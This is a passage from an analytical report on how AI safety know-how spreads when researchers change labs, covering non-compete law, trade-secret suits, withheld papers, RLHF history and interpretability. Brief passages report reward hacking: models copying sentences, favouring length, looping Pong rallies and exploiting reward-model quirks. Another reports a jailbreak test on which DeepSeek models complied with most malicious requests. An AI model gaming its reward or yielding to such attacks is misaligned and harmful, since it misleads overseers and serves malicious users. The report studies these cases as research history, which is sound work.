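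The firms that climbed were later worth about 10% more than their matches. This estimate rests on only 136 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Revenue and the number of AI staff also rose, but the evidence for higher profits was inconclusive. Improving prospects may be the real cause of these gains, as they may be for the link between network position and value. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and that financial results do not directly measure knowledge transfer. Their data cover only listed companies, up to 2022, and so leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

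*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) comes closer to the question by looking at where the recruits had worked before. For each of 3,502 listed American companies from 2010 to 2023, Wang and colleagues calculated a score: the average share of AI workers at the firms its AI recruits had come from, weighted by the number of recruits from each firm. If half the recruits came from a firm where 4% of staff worked on AI and half from a firm where 1% did, the company scored 2.5%. They then checked whether companies with higher scores sold more than their materials, capital and workforce would predict.

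Wang and colleagues estimate a small AI effect on productivity, about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% in earlier studies of ordinary IT staff. They consider the AI effect large for the number of workers involved, since only about 0.2% of workers were in AI jobs, compared with about 2% in IT.

The effect was no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues accounted for the kind of firm the recruits had left. Recruits seemed to help most if they came from firms that ran many product experiments or had a flat structure, with few layers of management. When the team included both features at once, only flatness still mattered. They conclude that such firms produce versatile people who can apply their knowledge elsewhere.

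That may be true, but their measure of flatness is a poor test of it. They sorted all job titles into just 12 management levels, then divided each firm's number of employees by the number of levels it had. A company with 120,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. Large companies will nearly always score as flat, so the result may only mean that recruits from large companies are more useful.

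Another, more general problem with the 0.5% is that Wang and colleagues compared companies with others in the same industry, not with their own past. A well-run company might sell more and also be good at attracting people from firms with a lot of AI staff, whether or not the recruits taught it anything. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this, partly by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. The results pointed in the same direction, but they draw no conclusion from the size of those results. Sales figures also don't show whether a recruit did excellent work alone or trained a whole department, a distinction that Singh and Agrawal were able to draw using patents.

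### Why patents and company value miss safety know-how

Safety researchers mostly write papers or internal reports and seldom apply for patents. Even if they applied more often, patent citations would work best for tracing knowledge that is already written down, because a patent has to describe the invention in writing. They would be less useful for tracing skills that can't be patented, such as an engineer's ability to tell from a few dozen sample answers that a training run is going wrong.

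Company value is a worse guide because good safety work may delay a product or reveal a fault in one already on sale, and much of the benefit goes to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. A lab's revenue could fall after it hires an outstanding safety team. A government institute has no share price to study.

Somebody could adapt Singh and Agrawal's method to research papers by matching the papers a safety researcher wrote before changing jobs with papers by a similar researcher who stayed. They would then count how often the new employer cited each set, leaving out citations in papers the recruit helped write. Enough cases would be hard to find. Singh and Agrawal had thousands of patents, while the leading labs may employ only a few hundred safety researchers in total, and most of those similar enough to serve as controls will have changed jobs too. Singh and Agrawal also used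 only patents with a single inventor, so that there was no doubt whose idea had moved. The same rule would exclude most AI safety papers, which tend to have many authors. The method would also miss anything a lab learned from a recruit but did not publish.

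## Non-compete clauses, trade secrets and withheld papers

Many employment contracts contain a non-compete clause, which may stop a researcher from joining a rival lab for a set time after leaving. Even without one, trade-secret law limits what knowledge from the old job the researcher may use in the new one. Labs also choose which results to publish, which affects how much outsiders can learn without hiring the labs' researchers.

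### Michigan's accidental experiment

For most of the twentieth century, Michigan did not allow employers to enforce non-compete clauses. In 1985 legislators reformed the state's competition law and repealed a batch of older statutes, apparently without noticing that one of them contained this ban. From then on, a Michigan employer could sue an engineer who left to join a competitor.

The accident is useful to researchers because legislators usually change a law for a reason, and that reason can distort a before-and-after comparison. If Michigan had allowed non-competes because its firms were losing engineers, the comparison would mix up the effect of the law with that of whatever was drawing the engineers away. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) uses patents to follow inventors in Michigan and in states that did not enforce the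 clauses before or after 1985. It compares the change in Michigan with the change in those states, as Singh and Agrawal did for hiring, and allows for changes in the car industry. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employer, relative to inventors in the other states.

The fall was modest on average but sharper among inventors with firm-specific skills and those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A specialist has few possible employers, and most of them compete with the current one. Safety researchers are probably more like these specialists than like the average engineer, since only a handful of organisations test or align frontier models.

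The clauses also seem to have wasted some know-how. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) studied technical professionals in Michigan and linked the 1985 law to more moves between industries, at lower wages. The lower pay suggests that people had moved to fields where their old skills were less useful. Other inventors left for states that did not enforce non-competes, especially those who collaborated more and whose work had more influence.

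### Why California bans the clauses

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of computer firms around Boston. Engineers in the Valley changed jobs often and discussed their work with friends at competing firms, while Boston's firms kept more to themselves and expected loyalty. Saxenian thought this openness helped the Valley pull ahead in the 1980s.

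The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the difference in culture had a legal cause, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. Every firm would like to keep its own staff while hiring freely from its rivals, but if they all keep their staff, knowledge stops circulating and they may all end up worse off. California's ban stops firms from using non-competes to keep staff, so a firm that loses an engineer to a competitor can hire one from another firm.

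Boston and Silicon Valley alone are weak evidence for a theory of growth, since the two regions differed in much besides employment law. Michigan's experience supports the claim that enforcing non-competes keeps people with their employers. It also gives some support to the rest of Gilson's argument, because fewer workers there moved into new types of job after 1985. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, call the clauses an underappreciated lever for policymakers who want to influence entrepreneurship.

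The main argument for non-competes is Arrow's worry about leakage, applied to staff training. A firm that spends a year teaching an engineer to run large experiments loses much of its investment if a rival hires the engineer a month later, so it may teach less. The economist Evan Starr found some evidence for this in *Consider This* (2019), a study of American workers. In occupations where the clauses are common, moving from no enforcement of non-competes to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training but about 4% lower wages.

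Balan (2021), an employee of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the research and thought the benefits of non-competes were too small for a ban to cause major economic damage. Balan also pointed out that the clauses make it harder to leave an abusive employer, a harm economists seldom measure. They would also make it harder for a safety researcher to leave a lab over its handling of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both developed in California, where neither could rely on non-competes, and both still spent heavily on research.

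### The rules that bind AI researchers now

California's ban on non-competes covers most staff at the American frontier labs, and since 2024 the state has also treated them as void when the employee signed them elsewhere. The FTC proposed a nationwide ban in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so each state still sets its own policy.

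In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a court will enforce a non-compete only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. Law Gazette, reporting on a government working paper, noted that employees may obey an unreasonable one anyway because they fear a lawsuit. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete in their contracts.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff were bound by non-compete clauses. Former employees described six-month clauses for people working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and clauses of up to a year for some senior researchers. Google said that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

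According to the law firm Blake Morgan, the previous British government proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in 2023 but never enacted it. In November 2025 the UK government argued in a working paper that non-competes limit knowledge spillovers, and invited views on four options. As described in Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*, these ranged from an outright ban to a ban below a salary threshold combined with a three-month limit. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. Crane (2026) points out in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the announcement gave no detail of the law's contents. The Budget later that month offered employers little more, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

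A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would probably not help AI researchers, because frontier labs pay high salaries. The combined option could cut a 12-month clause to three months.

Employers could respond by lengthening gardening leave, during which someone who has resigned is still paid but doesn't work. Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts this in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, whose founders came from DeepMind, published an open letter in which 20 founders objected to long notice periods and gardening leave as well as non-competes. According to Sizov's report for InternetUA (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to look at long notice periods too.

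### What a year's wait does to know-how

Nobody seems to have measured how fast safety know-how goes out of date, but the rate determines how much of its value is left after a wait. If a piece of know-how loses half its value every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is 2^(−t/h).

| Time for know-how to lose half its value | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
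|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 10 years | 98% | 97% | 93% |

The top row might describe a trick for getting one model to reveal what it can do, which is of little use once the lab replaces that model. The bottom row is closer to the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov. A year's wait therefore makes most of the recruit's detailed knowledge out of date but leaves most of their judgment intact. The researcher also goes a year without practice and without access to a frontier lab's computers or unreleased models.

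An evaluator needs both kinds of know-how because it has to test the newest models, but it may not have to wait as long as a rival lab to hire people who have it. A non-compete normally covers competitors, and a government institute or non-profit tester does not sell AI models. Much depends on the contract's wording, and gardening leave can rule out any other job while it lasts. A new safety institution should ask candidates what their contracts say, because someone who can't join another lab for a year may be free to join a public institute at once.

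### Skills that leavers may use and secrets they may not

A researcher who is not bound by a non-compete may use general skill and experience in a new job, but not the old employer's trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An engineer who can tell from a few dozen sample answers that a training run is going wrong may use that ability at any lab, but may not bring the old lab's training code or a confidential list of prompts that defeat its safeguards, even if the list is memorised rather than copied. These duties also bind researchers who were dismissed, such as those OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

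Failed experiments are harder to classify. The knowledge that a method does not work can be a trade secret if it took long and expensive research to establish. But a researcher who advises new colleagues against a method may be drawing on years of general experience, one confidential result, or both, and may not be sure which.

The law is probably better at preventing the transfer of codified knowledge than of tacit knowledge. A company that sues has to identify the secret it has lost, which is much easier with a file than with a former employee's sense of when to distrust a good result. A recruit can therefore lawfully bring much of the know-how that papers leave out.

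Some American states let an employer argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California's courts reject this theory of "inevitable disclosure". Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rejection to a 2002 case in which the court reasoned that the theory would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes. A company suing over a trade secret in California has to show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret, not merely that they possessed it.

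### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI ran into this requirement when it sued over departures to OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code or other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers.

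xAI soon won a temporary order against Li. It barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. For Li, the result was much like a non-compete, in a state that does not allow them. But xAI obtained it by alleging that he had taken specific material, which it could not have done against someone who left with nothing but experience.

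Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had pointed out that several departing employees dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and downloaded files while negotiating their offers. It had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems or made a job conditional on them. Tishler observes that the earlier order against Li also hurt xAI, because Li never started work at OpenAI and xAI therefore had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

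xAI filed a new version in March, with more about how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin dismissed that too, on 15 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they did so. She dismissed the case with prejudice, which prevents xAI from filing the same claims again, and called any further attempt "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide the separate suit against Li.

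At least in California, a safety institution that hires from the labs can ask candidates what they have worked on, but it should tell them not to bring any files.

The rulings leave open the possibility that something of value reached OpenAI. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has used a particular piece of code or method in an AI model, and Tishler notes that courts have not relaxed their requirements to account for this. She advises companies to look for outward signs before they sue, such as a sudden jump in a rival's capabilities. This is similar to comparing a lab's work before and after a researcher joins, and it has the same weakness, since the rival may have bought more computing power in the same month.

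### Papers that labs hold back

A lab can also keep knowledge from its rivals by not publishing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Nolan, the aim was to prevent competitors from benefiting from DeepMind's research. Staff found it harder to publish, particularly when a paper could expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

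An embargo does more to make a researcher attractive to rival labs if she can move before her paper appears. Suppose a DeepMind researcher in California finishes a paper and resigns on the same day. She can join a rival within weeks, months before the paper is published. She is not allowed to disclose the unpublished method, but she can use the general skill she gained while developing it. If she works in London under a 12-month non-compete clause, the rival's staff will have had six months to work from the published paper by the time she can start.

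When a lab withholds a paper, outsiders have much less to work from and depend more on researchers who move. Those researchers can lawfully supply only part of what is missing. Their new colleagues would have to rediscover the method, as later nuclear programmes did with bomb design, though they would have someone with them who knows that it works and has a feel for the problem. Institutions that can't afford to hire such people lose the most, because papers were their main way of keeping up.

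Withholding papers may also encourage researchers to leave. Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind became less able to attract and keep staff at the same time as it tightened its publication rules. Current and former employees also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

### Whether labs treat safety findings differently

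These restrictions seem to cover safety findings too. One DeepMind employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security vulnerabilities, and said that it publishes them after giving the company concerned a chance to fix the flaw. Both sources spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check unpublished work.

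Contracts can also restrict what people say after they leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepMind staff were challenging a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, which they feared could silence warnings about AI risks. Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former staff and that it now offers recruits different terms. Researchers also want it to rewrite the older contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

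British law already prevents an employer from using a contract to block protected whistleblowing, such as reporting a danger to health or safety. A technical opinion that one of a lab's tests is unreliable might not qualify for this protection. A former employee who feared a lawsuit might keep quiet about the test, even though a new evaluator would want to know.

No frontier lab appears to have promised to exempt safety research from its publication review. Anthropic has come closest with *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which says the company generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable. This policy leaves more room for safety papers but does not commit Anthropic to releasing them. Labs sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 after testing each other's models.

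A formal exemption would also require somebody to decide which papers count as safety research. That would be difficult with papers on a method such as RLHF, which labs have used both to make models refuse dangerous requests and to make chatbots that people will pay for.

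## Training from human feedback at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a convenient first case from AI because its developers published the early work, most of their papers list who did what, and several of the developers later changed employers. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and a larger group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. By the end of 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic had both trained chatbots with RLHF.

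### How the method works

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to improve summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model already trained on human-written summaries. Paid labellers picked the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on these choices. They then used the reward model's scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

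In one post, a young man about to cycle to the beach on his first date asks for tips. Suppose summary A mentions that it is his first date, summary B leaves this out, and the labeller prefers A. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, it predicts this choice with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is −ln P(A). With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, P(A) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's. OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

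The reinforcement learning also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The model maximises

R = r − β ln(p_new / p_start),

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to a summary, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made summary A 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, and A's reward falls from 1.2 to 0.97. This keeps the model from writing the same kind of summary every time. It also keeps the summaries close to the ones on which the reward model learned, since its scores may mean little for very different text.

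Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

### Labellers, instructions and misleading scores

OpenAI's previous attempt had gone less well, mostly because of the labelling. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which are usually accurate. Copied sentences made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human ones 96% of the time, perhaps because they could work quickly by mainly checking for copying. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60%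 of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

For the 2020 paper, the team managed the labellers much more closely. It gave them paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest labellers. It also asked labellers to write down what they thought a summary meant before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The process took thousands of hours of labelling and a good deal of the researchers' time.

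Even with good labels, a rising reward model score can be misleading. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models progressively harder against an early reward model, then had people judge the summaries. Quality improved at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep improving. The reward model also favored longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation alone.

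*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had described a similar problem in the video game Pong. When the researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They recommended collecting comparisons throughout training.

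A bug at OpenAI once reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate badly. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, because the labellers had been told to rate such text especially low. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

These teams wrote down much more than Collins's laser builders did. A reader of the 2019 paper knows to tell labellers how to handle copying. But a team training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests has to write different instructions, and it will probably make mistakes that it couldn't have learned to avoid from any paper on summarisation.

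### Who moved, and what they published

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in less than an hour. DeepMind therefore had first-hand experience of the method before it hired anyone from OpenAI.

Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind and later became chief scientist of UK AISI. At DeepMind in 2022, he was one of three supervisors of Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it with 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They asked labellers about one rule at a time, which made the instructions easier to follow. When people tried to make Sparrow break a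 rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff, including Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, and Ben Mann, whom Fletcher and Khan describe as a former OpenAI engineer. Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), compared ways to make a model "helpful, honest, and harmless" and studied how well models learn human preferences. Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported a full RLHF system.

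The table shows how many of each later paper's authors had also co-written one of the three early papers. The last column shows how many had co-written the 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

| Paper | Lab | Authors | Also on the 2017, 2019 or 2020 feedback papers | Also on the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Anthropic | 22 | 2 (Amodei, Brown) | 8 |
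| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | 31 | 2 (Amodei, Brown) | 8 |
| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | 34 | 1 (Irving) | 0 |

Anthropic began with a group that had trained very large models together. Only two of them, Amodei and Brown, had published on RLHF, and both had also worked on GPT-3. The 2017 paper had three DeepMind authors, none of whom worked on Sparrow.

Author lists are an incomplete record of experience. Stiennon and colleagues thank Mann for helping to train the models they started from. Amanda Askell is an author of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which applied RLHF to a general assistant, but she was at Anthropic by the time it came out in March 2022. A count based on publication dates alone could therefore put her at the wrong lab. At Anthropic she recruited and trained the people who compared the model's answers, a part of the work that is especially hard to learn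 from a paper.

### What the moves added

By 2021, OpenAI had published a lot of material for copying the method, including the equations, the training settings, the 2019 instructions to labellers and the 2020 comparisons of summaries. It released training code for a small model in 2019, but in 2020 it released only code for running its models. Anthropic's researchers used the summarisation data in their experiments.

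Anthropic was a new company, so it had no earlier record to compare with its later work. Its founders also brought the ambition to do this research, which matters as much as knowing how. DeepMind's case is easier to judge. It had worked with OpenAI in 2017, and again in 2018 on a paper about Atari games that Irving co-wrote while at OpenAI. Its researchers had also published a research plan built around reward models. DeepMind would probably have trained a chatbot with RLHF even if Irving had stayed at OpenAI.

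One detail of Anthropic's system shows how hard it is to tell whether know-how came from the people a lab hired or from published papers. In 2019 OpenAI tried to collect comparisons continuously while the model trained, and found that this complicated the software and made bad labelling hard to catch. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues compromised between the two by updating their models about once a week. Amodei and Brown had experienced the earlier problems at OpenAI and may have suggested this, but anyone could have found the same advice in the paper.

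DeepMind and Anthropic both show signs of learning by hiring. At DeepMind, Irving's colleagues built Sparrow's reward models and did its reinforcement learning, while he supervised and worked on retrieval, data collection and the writing. Two of those colleagues, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, had moved to OpenAI by 2024, where they helped train a model to find bugs that human raters miss. At Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen did much of the early work on learning preferences, and neither had co-written OpenAI's feedback papers. Brown's listed contribution in 2021 was leading the training infrastructure work.

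Anthropic's staff also made their own discoveries. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the chatbot against one and checked it with the other. When the two scores diverged, the chatbot was exploiting quirks of the first reward model. This test lets a newcomer check for something that would otherwise take an experienced engineer's judgement, but it would miss a quirk that both reward models shared, such as giving higher scores to longer answers.

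They also reported a mistake in asking labellers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful of two replies. This gave them many examples of bad behaviour but was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. They advised other teams to read their analysis before trying the same thing.

Two researchers who had co-written OpenAI's feedback papers left for Anthropic, but enough of the team stayed to continue the work. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had all worked on the 2020 paper, went on to work on InstructGPT, which OpenAI followed with ChatGPT in November 2022.

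### Learning from papers and from other models

Some groups made substantial progress without recruits from OpenAI. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, an academic group, independently trained a summariser with a reward model learned from human ratings. Their central idea was the same as OpenAI's, though they had ratings of only 2,500 summaries and a much smaller computing budget. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in simpler settings.

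A later replication gives a better idea of what OpenAI's papers left out. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Shengyi Huang and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 summarisation work from scratch and listed more than 20 details that affected the result. For example, engineers often use the end-of-text marker to fill unused space too. If the training code then ignores all such markers, the model never learns when to stop writing. Like the laser builders' long lead, this detail is easy to write down once somebody has noticed it.

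Huang's larger models did better than the small model OpenAI had released, so the public record was enough for a capable team to replicate the work. But the replication came more than three years after the original and used OpenAI's comparisons. The team did not have to recruit labellers, write their instructions or notice that the wrong behaviour was being rewarded, which had caused OpenAI so much trouble in 2019.

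Chinese labs are a larger comparison group. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, note that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with those of the three leading labs without competing for the same staff. The best Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones. If know-how travelled mainly with people who changed jobs, the gap should be much wider. The two workforces overlap a little, because some Chinese researchers studied or worked in the United States before returning.

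These labs can also learn from their rivals' models. A chatbot's answers reflect the preferences of the labellers who helped train it, so another lab can collect thousands of answers and train its own model to imitate them. In 2023 a Stanford team did this with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and built a passable assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs similarly. Imitation gives a lab the results of feedback training without teaching its staff how to produce them. A safety institution would gain little from it, because its staff need to understand why a model behaves badly.

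A competitive model is not necessarily safe, either. In September 2025 the American institute, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting round safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek may have lacked the know-how to prevent this, or may have given safeguards a low priority. CAISI, as an agency of a government competing with China, also had a political interest in the comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that safety know-how spreads as easily as the ability to build a good model.

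### Spreading capability along with safety

RLHF made language models much easier to sell. ChatGPT's success persuaded other companies to invest heavily in similar products. Critics within AI safety argue that research meant to control AI accelerated its development. On this view, a researcher who takes RLHF to a new lab gives that lab a commercial advantage as well as a safety method.

The developers knew that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could serve capability as well as safety. Ziegler and colleagues thought it important for both. Askell and colleagues warned that their comparisons of training methods could help people who cared nothing for safety, and that others could use efficient alignment techniques for censorship or misinformation. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests but made larger ones somewhat better at many of them.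 It also improved the programming of models already specialised in code.

Bai and colleagues welcomed this because a lab has little reason to release an unaligned model if the aligned one is also more useful. Askell and colleagues added that researchers need practice aligning current models before they attempt more powerful ones. Paul Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, would have made chatbots nearly as useful at the time, and that companies would have adopted RLHF before long anyway.

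Böhm's independent work supports Christiano's last point. But if companies would soon have adopted RLHF without its early developers, those developers also deserve less credit for spreading it as a safety method. Anyone who believes that Anthropic's founders made chatbots safer, but that competitors would have built equally capable ones without them, needs to explain why the founders made a difference only to safety. One possible explanation is that the market rewards helpfulness more reliably than refusing the right requests, so getting refusals right depends on people who care about it.

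The risk is smaller when an evaluator or a government institute hires an RLHF specialist to test models, because it gains the specialist's sense of how training goes wrong but does not use that knowledge to build a competing product.

### Feedback methods in 2026

Labs have replaced much of the human labelling with AI feedback. An early example was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used human comparisons to make a model helpful but AI feedback to make it harmless. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI model then judged which of two answers followed them better. Google researchers tested AI feedback on summaries of Reddit posts in 2023 and found that it worked about as well as human feedback.

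In 2023 a Stanford group led by Rafael Rafailov published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta used it the following year for its Llama 3 models. Labs also train models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. DeepSeek's researchers therefore knew from o1 that the approach could work when, four months later, they published a competing model, R1, along with much of its method.

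In 2026 the leading labs combine human comparisons, AI judgements based on written rules, and automatic checks. All three methods spread mainly through publication. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents describing how their models should behave, which serve some of the same purposes as the labeller instructions of 2019. The two companies reveal much less about how they turn those documents into training data, how they mix rewards and which combinations failed. Outsiders still have to learn these things by hiring someone who knows them or by rediscovering them.

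The labs still pay heavily for people with this experience. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, who had led its work on training models after their initial training on text, a stage that includes RLHF. He had left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, and two other members of its founding team returned with him. But Kahn and Goldman quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought OpenAI may have wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising. What a lab pays for a recruit is therefore a poor measure of what the recruit knows.

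## Interpretability at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Mechanistic interpretability owes much of its direction to one researcher, Chris Olah. He worked on it at Google Brain, moved to OpenAI in 2018 and left to help found Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who worked with him at Anthropic, now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

The branch is called mechanistic interpretability, and its aim is to work out what each part of a model computes.

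### Image models at Google and OpenAI

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, by adding up the activations of earlier neurons, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. At Google, Olah and his colleagues published a way to see what a neuron responds to. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted it step by step to make one neuron as active as possible. If the image filled up with curves, the neuron probably detected curves.

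Two of Olah's Google collaborators, Ludwig Schubert and Shan Carter, also moved to OpenAI. There they and three others worked with him on a much closer study of InceptionV1, an image classifier built at Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposed that networks contain understandable features, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the weights connect these features into small circuits that researchers can read like an algorithm. It also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

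Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Photographs that strongly activated these neurons contained curves. When the researchers rotated the photographs, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a curve detector from simpler detectors. When they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, it behaved much like the original.

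Other neurons had no single clear meaning. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected "superposition", in which a network spreads each feature across many neurons to store more features than it has neurons.

### Language models at Anthropic

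Anthropic's first paper in this line, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), applied the same approach to language models with at most two layers. Nelson Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues found components that complete repeated phrases. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" comes up again, these components raise the probability of "Potter".

The neurons of language models looked even more muddled than those of image models, and the team blamed superposition. It turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder finds feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, and rebuilds x by adding up each feature's direction d multiplied by its strength:

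x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose a model has two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third alone. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A researcher then reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common.

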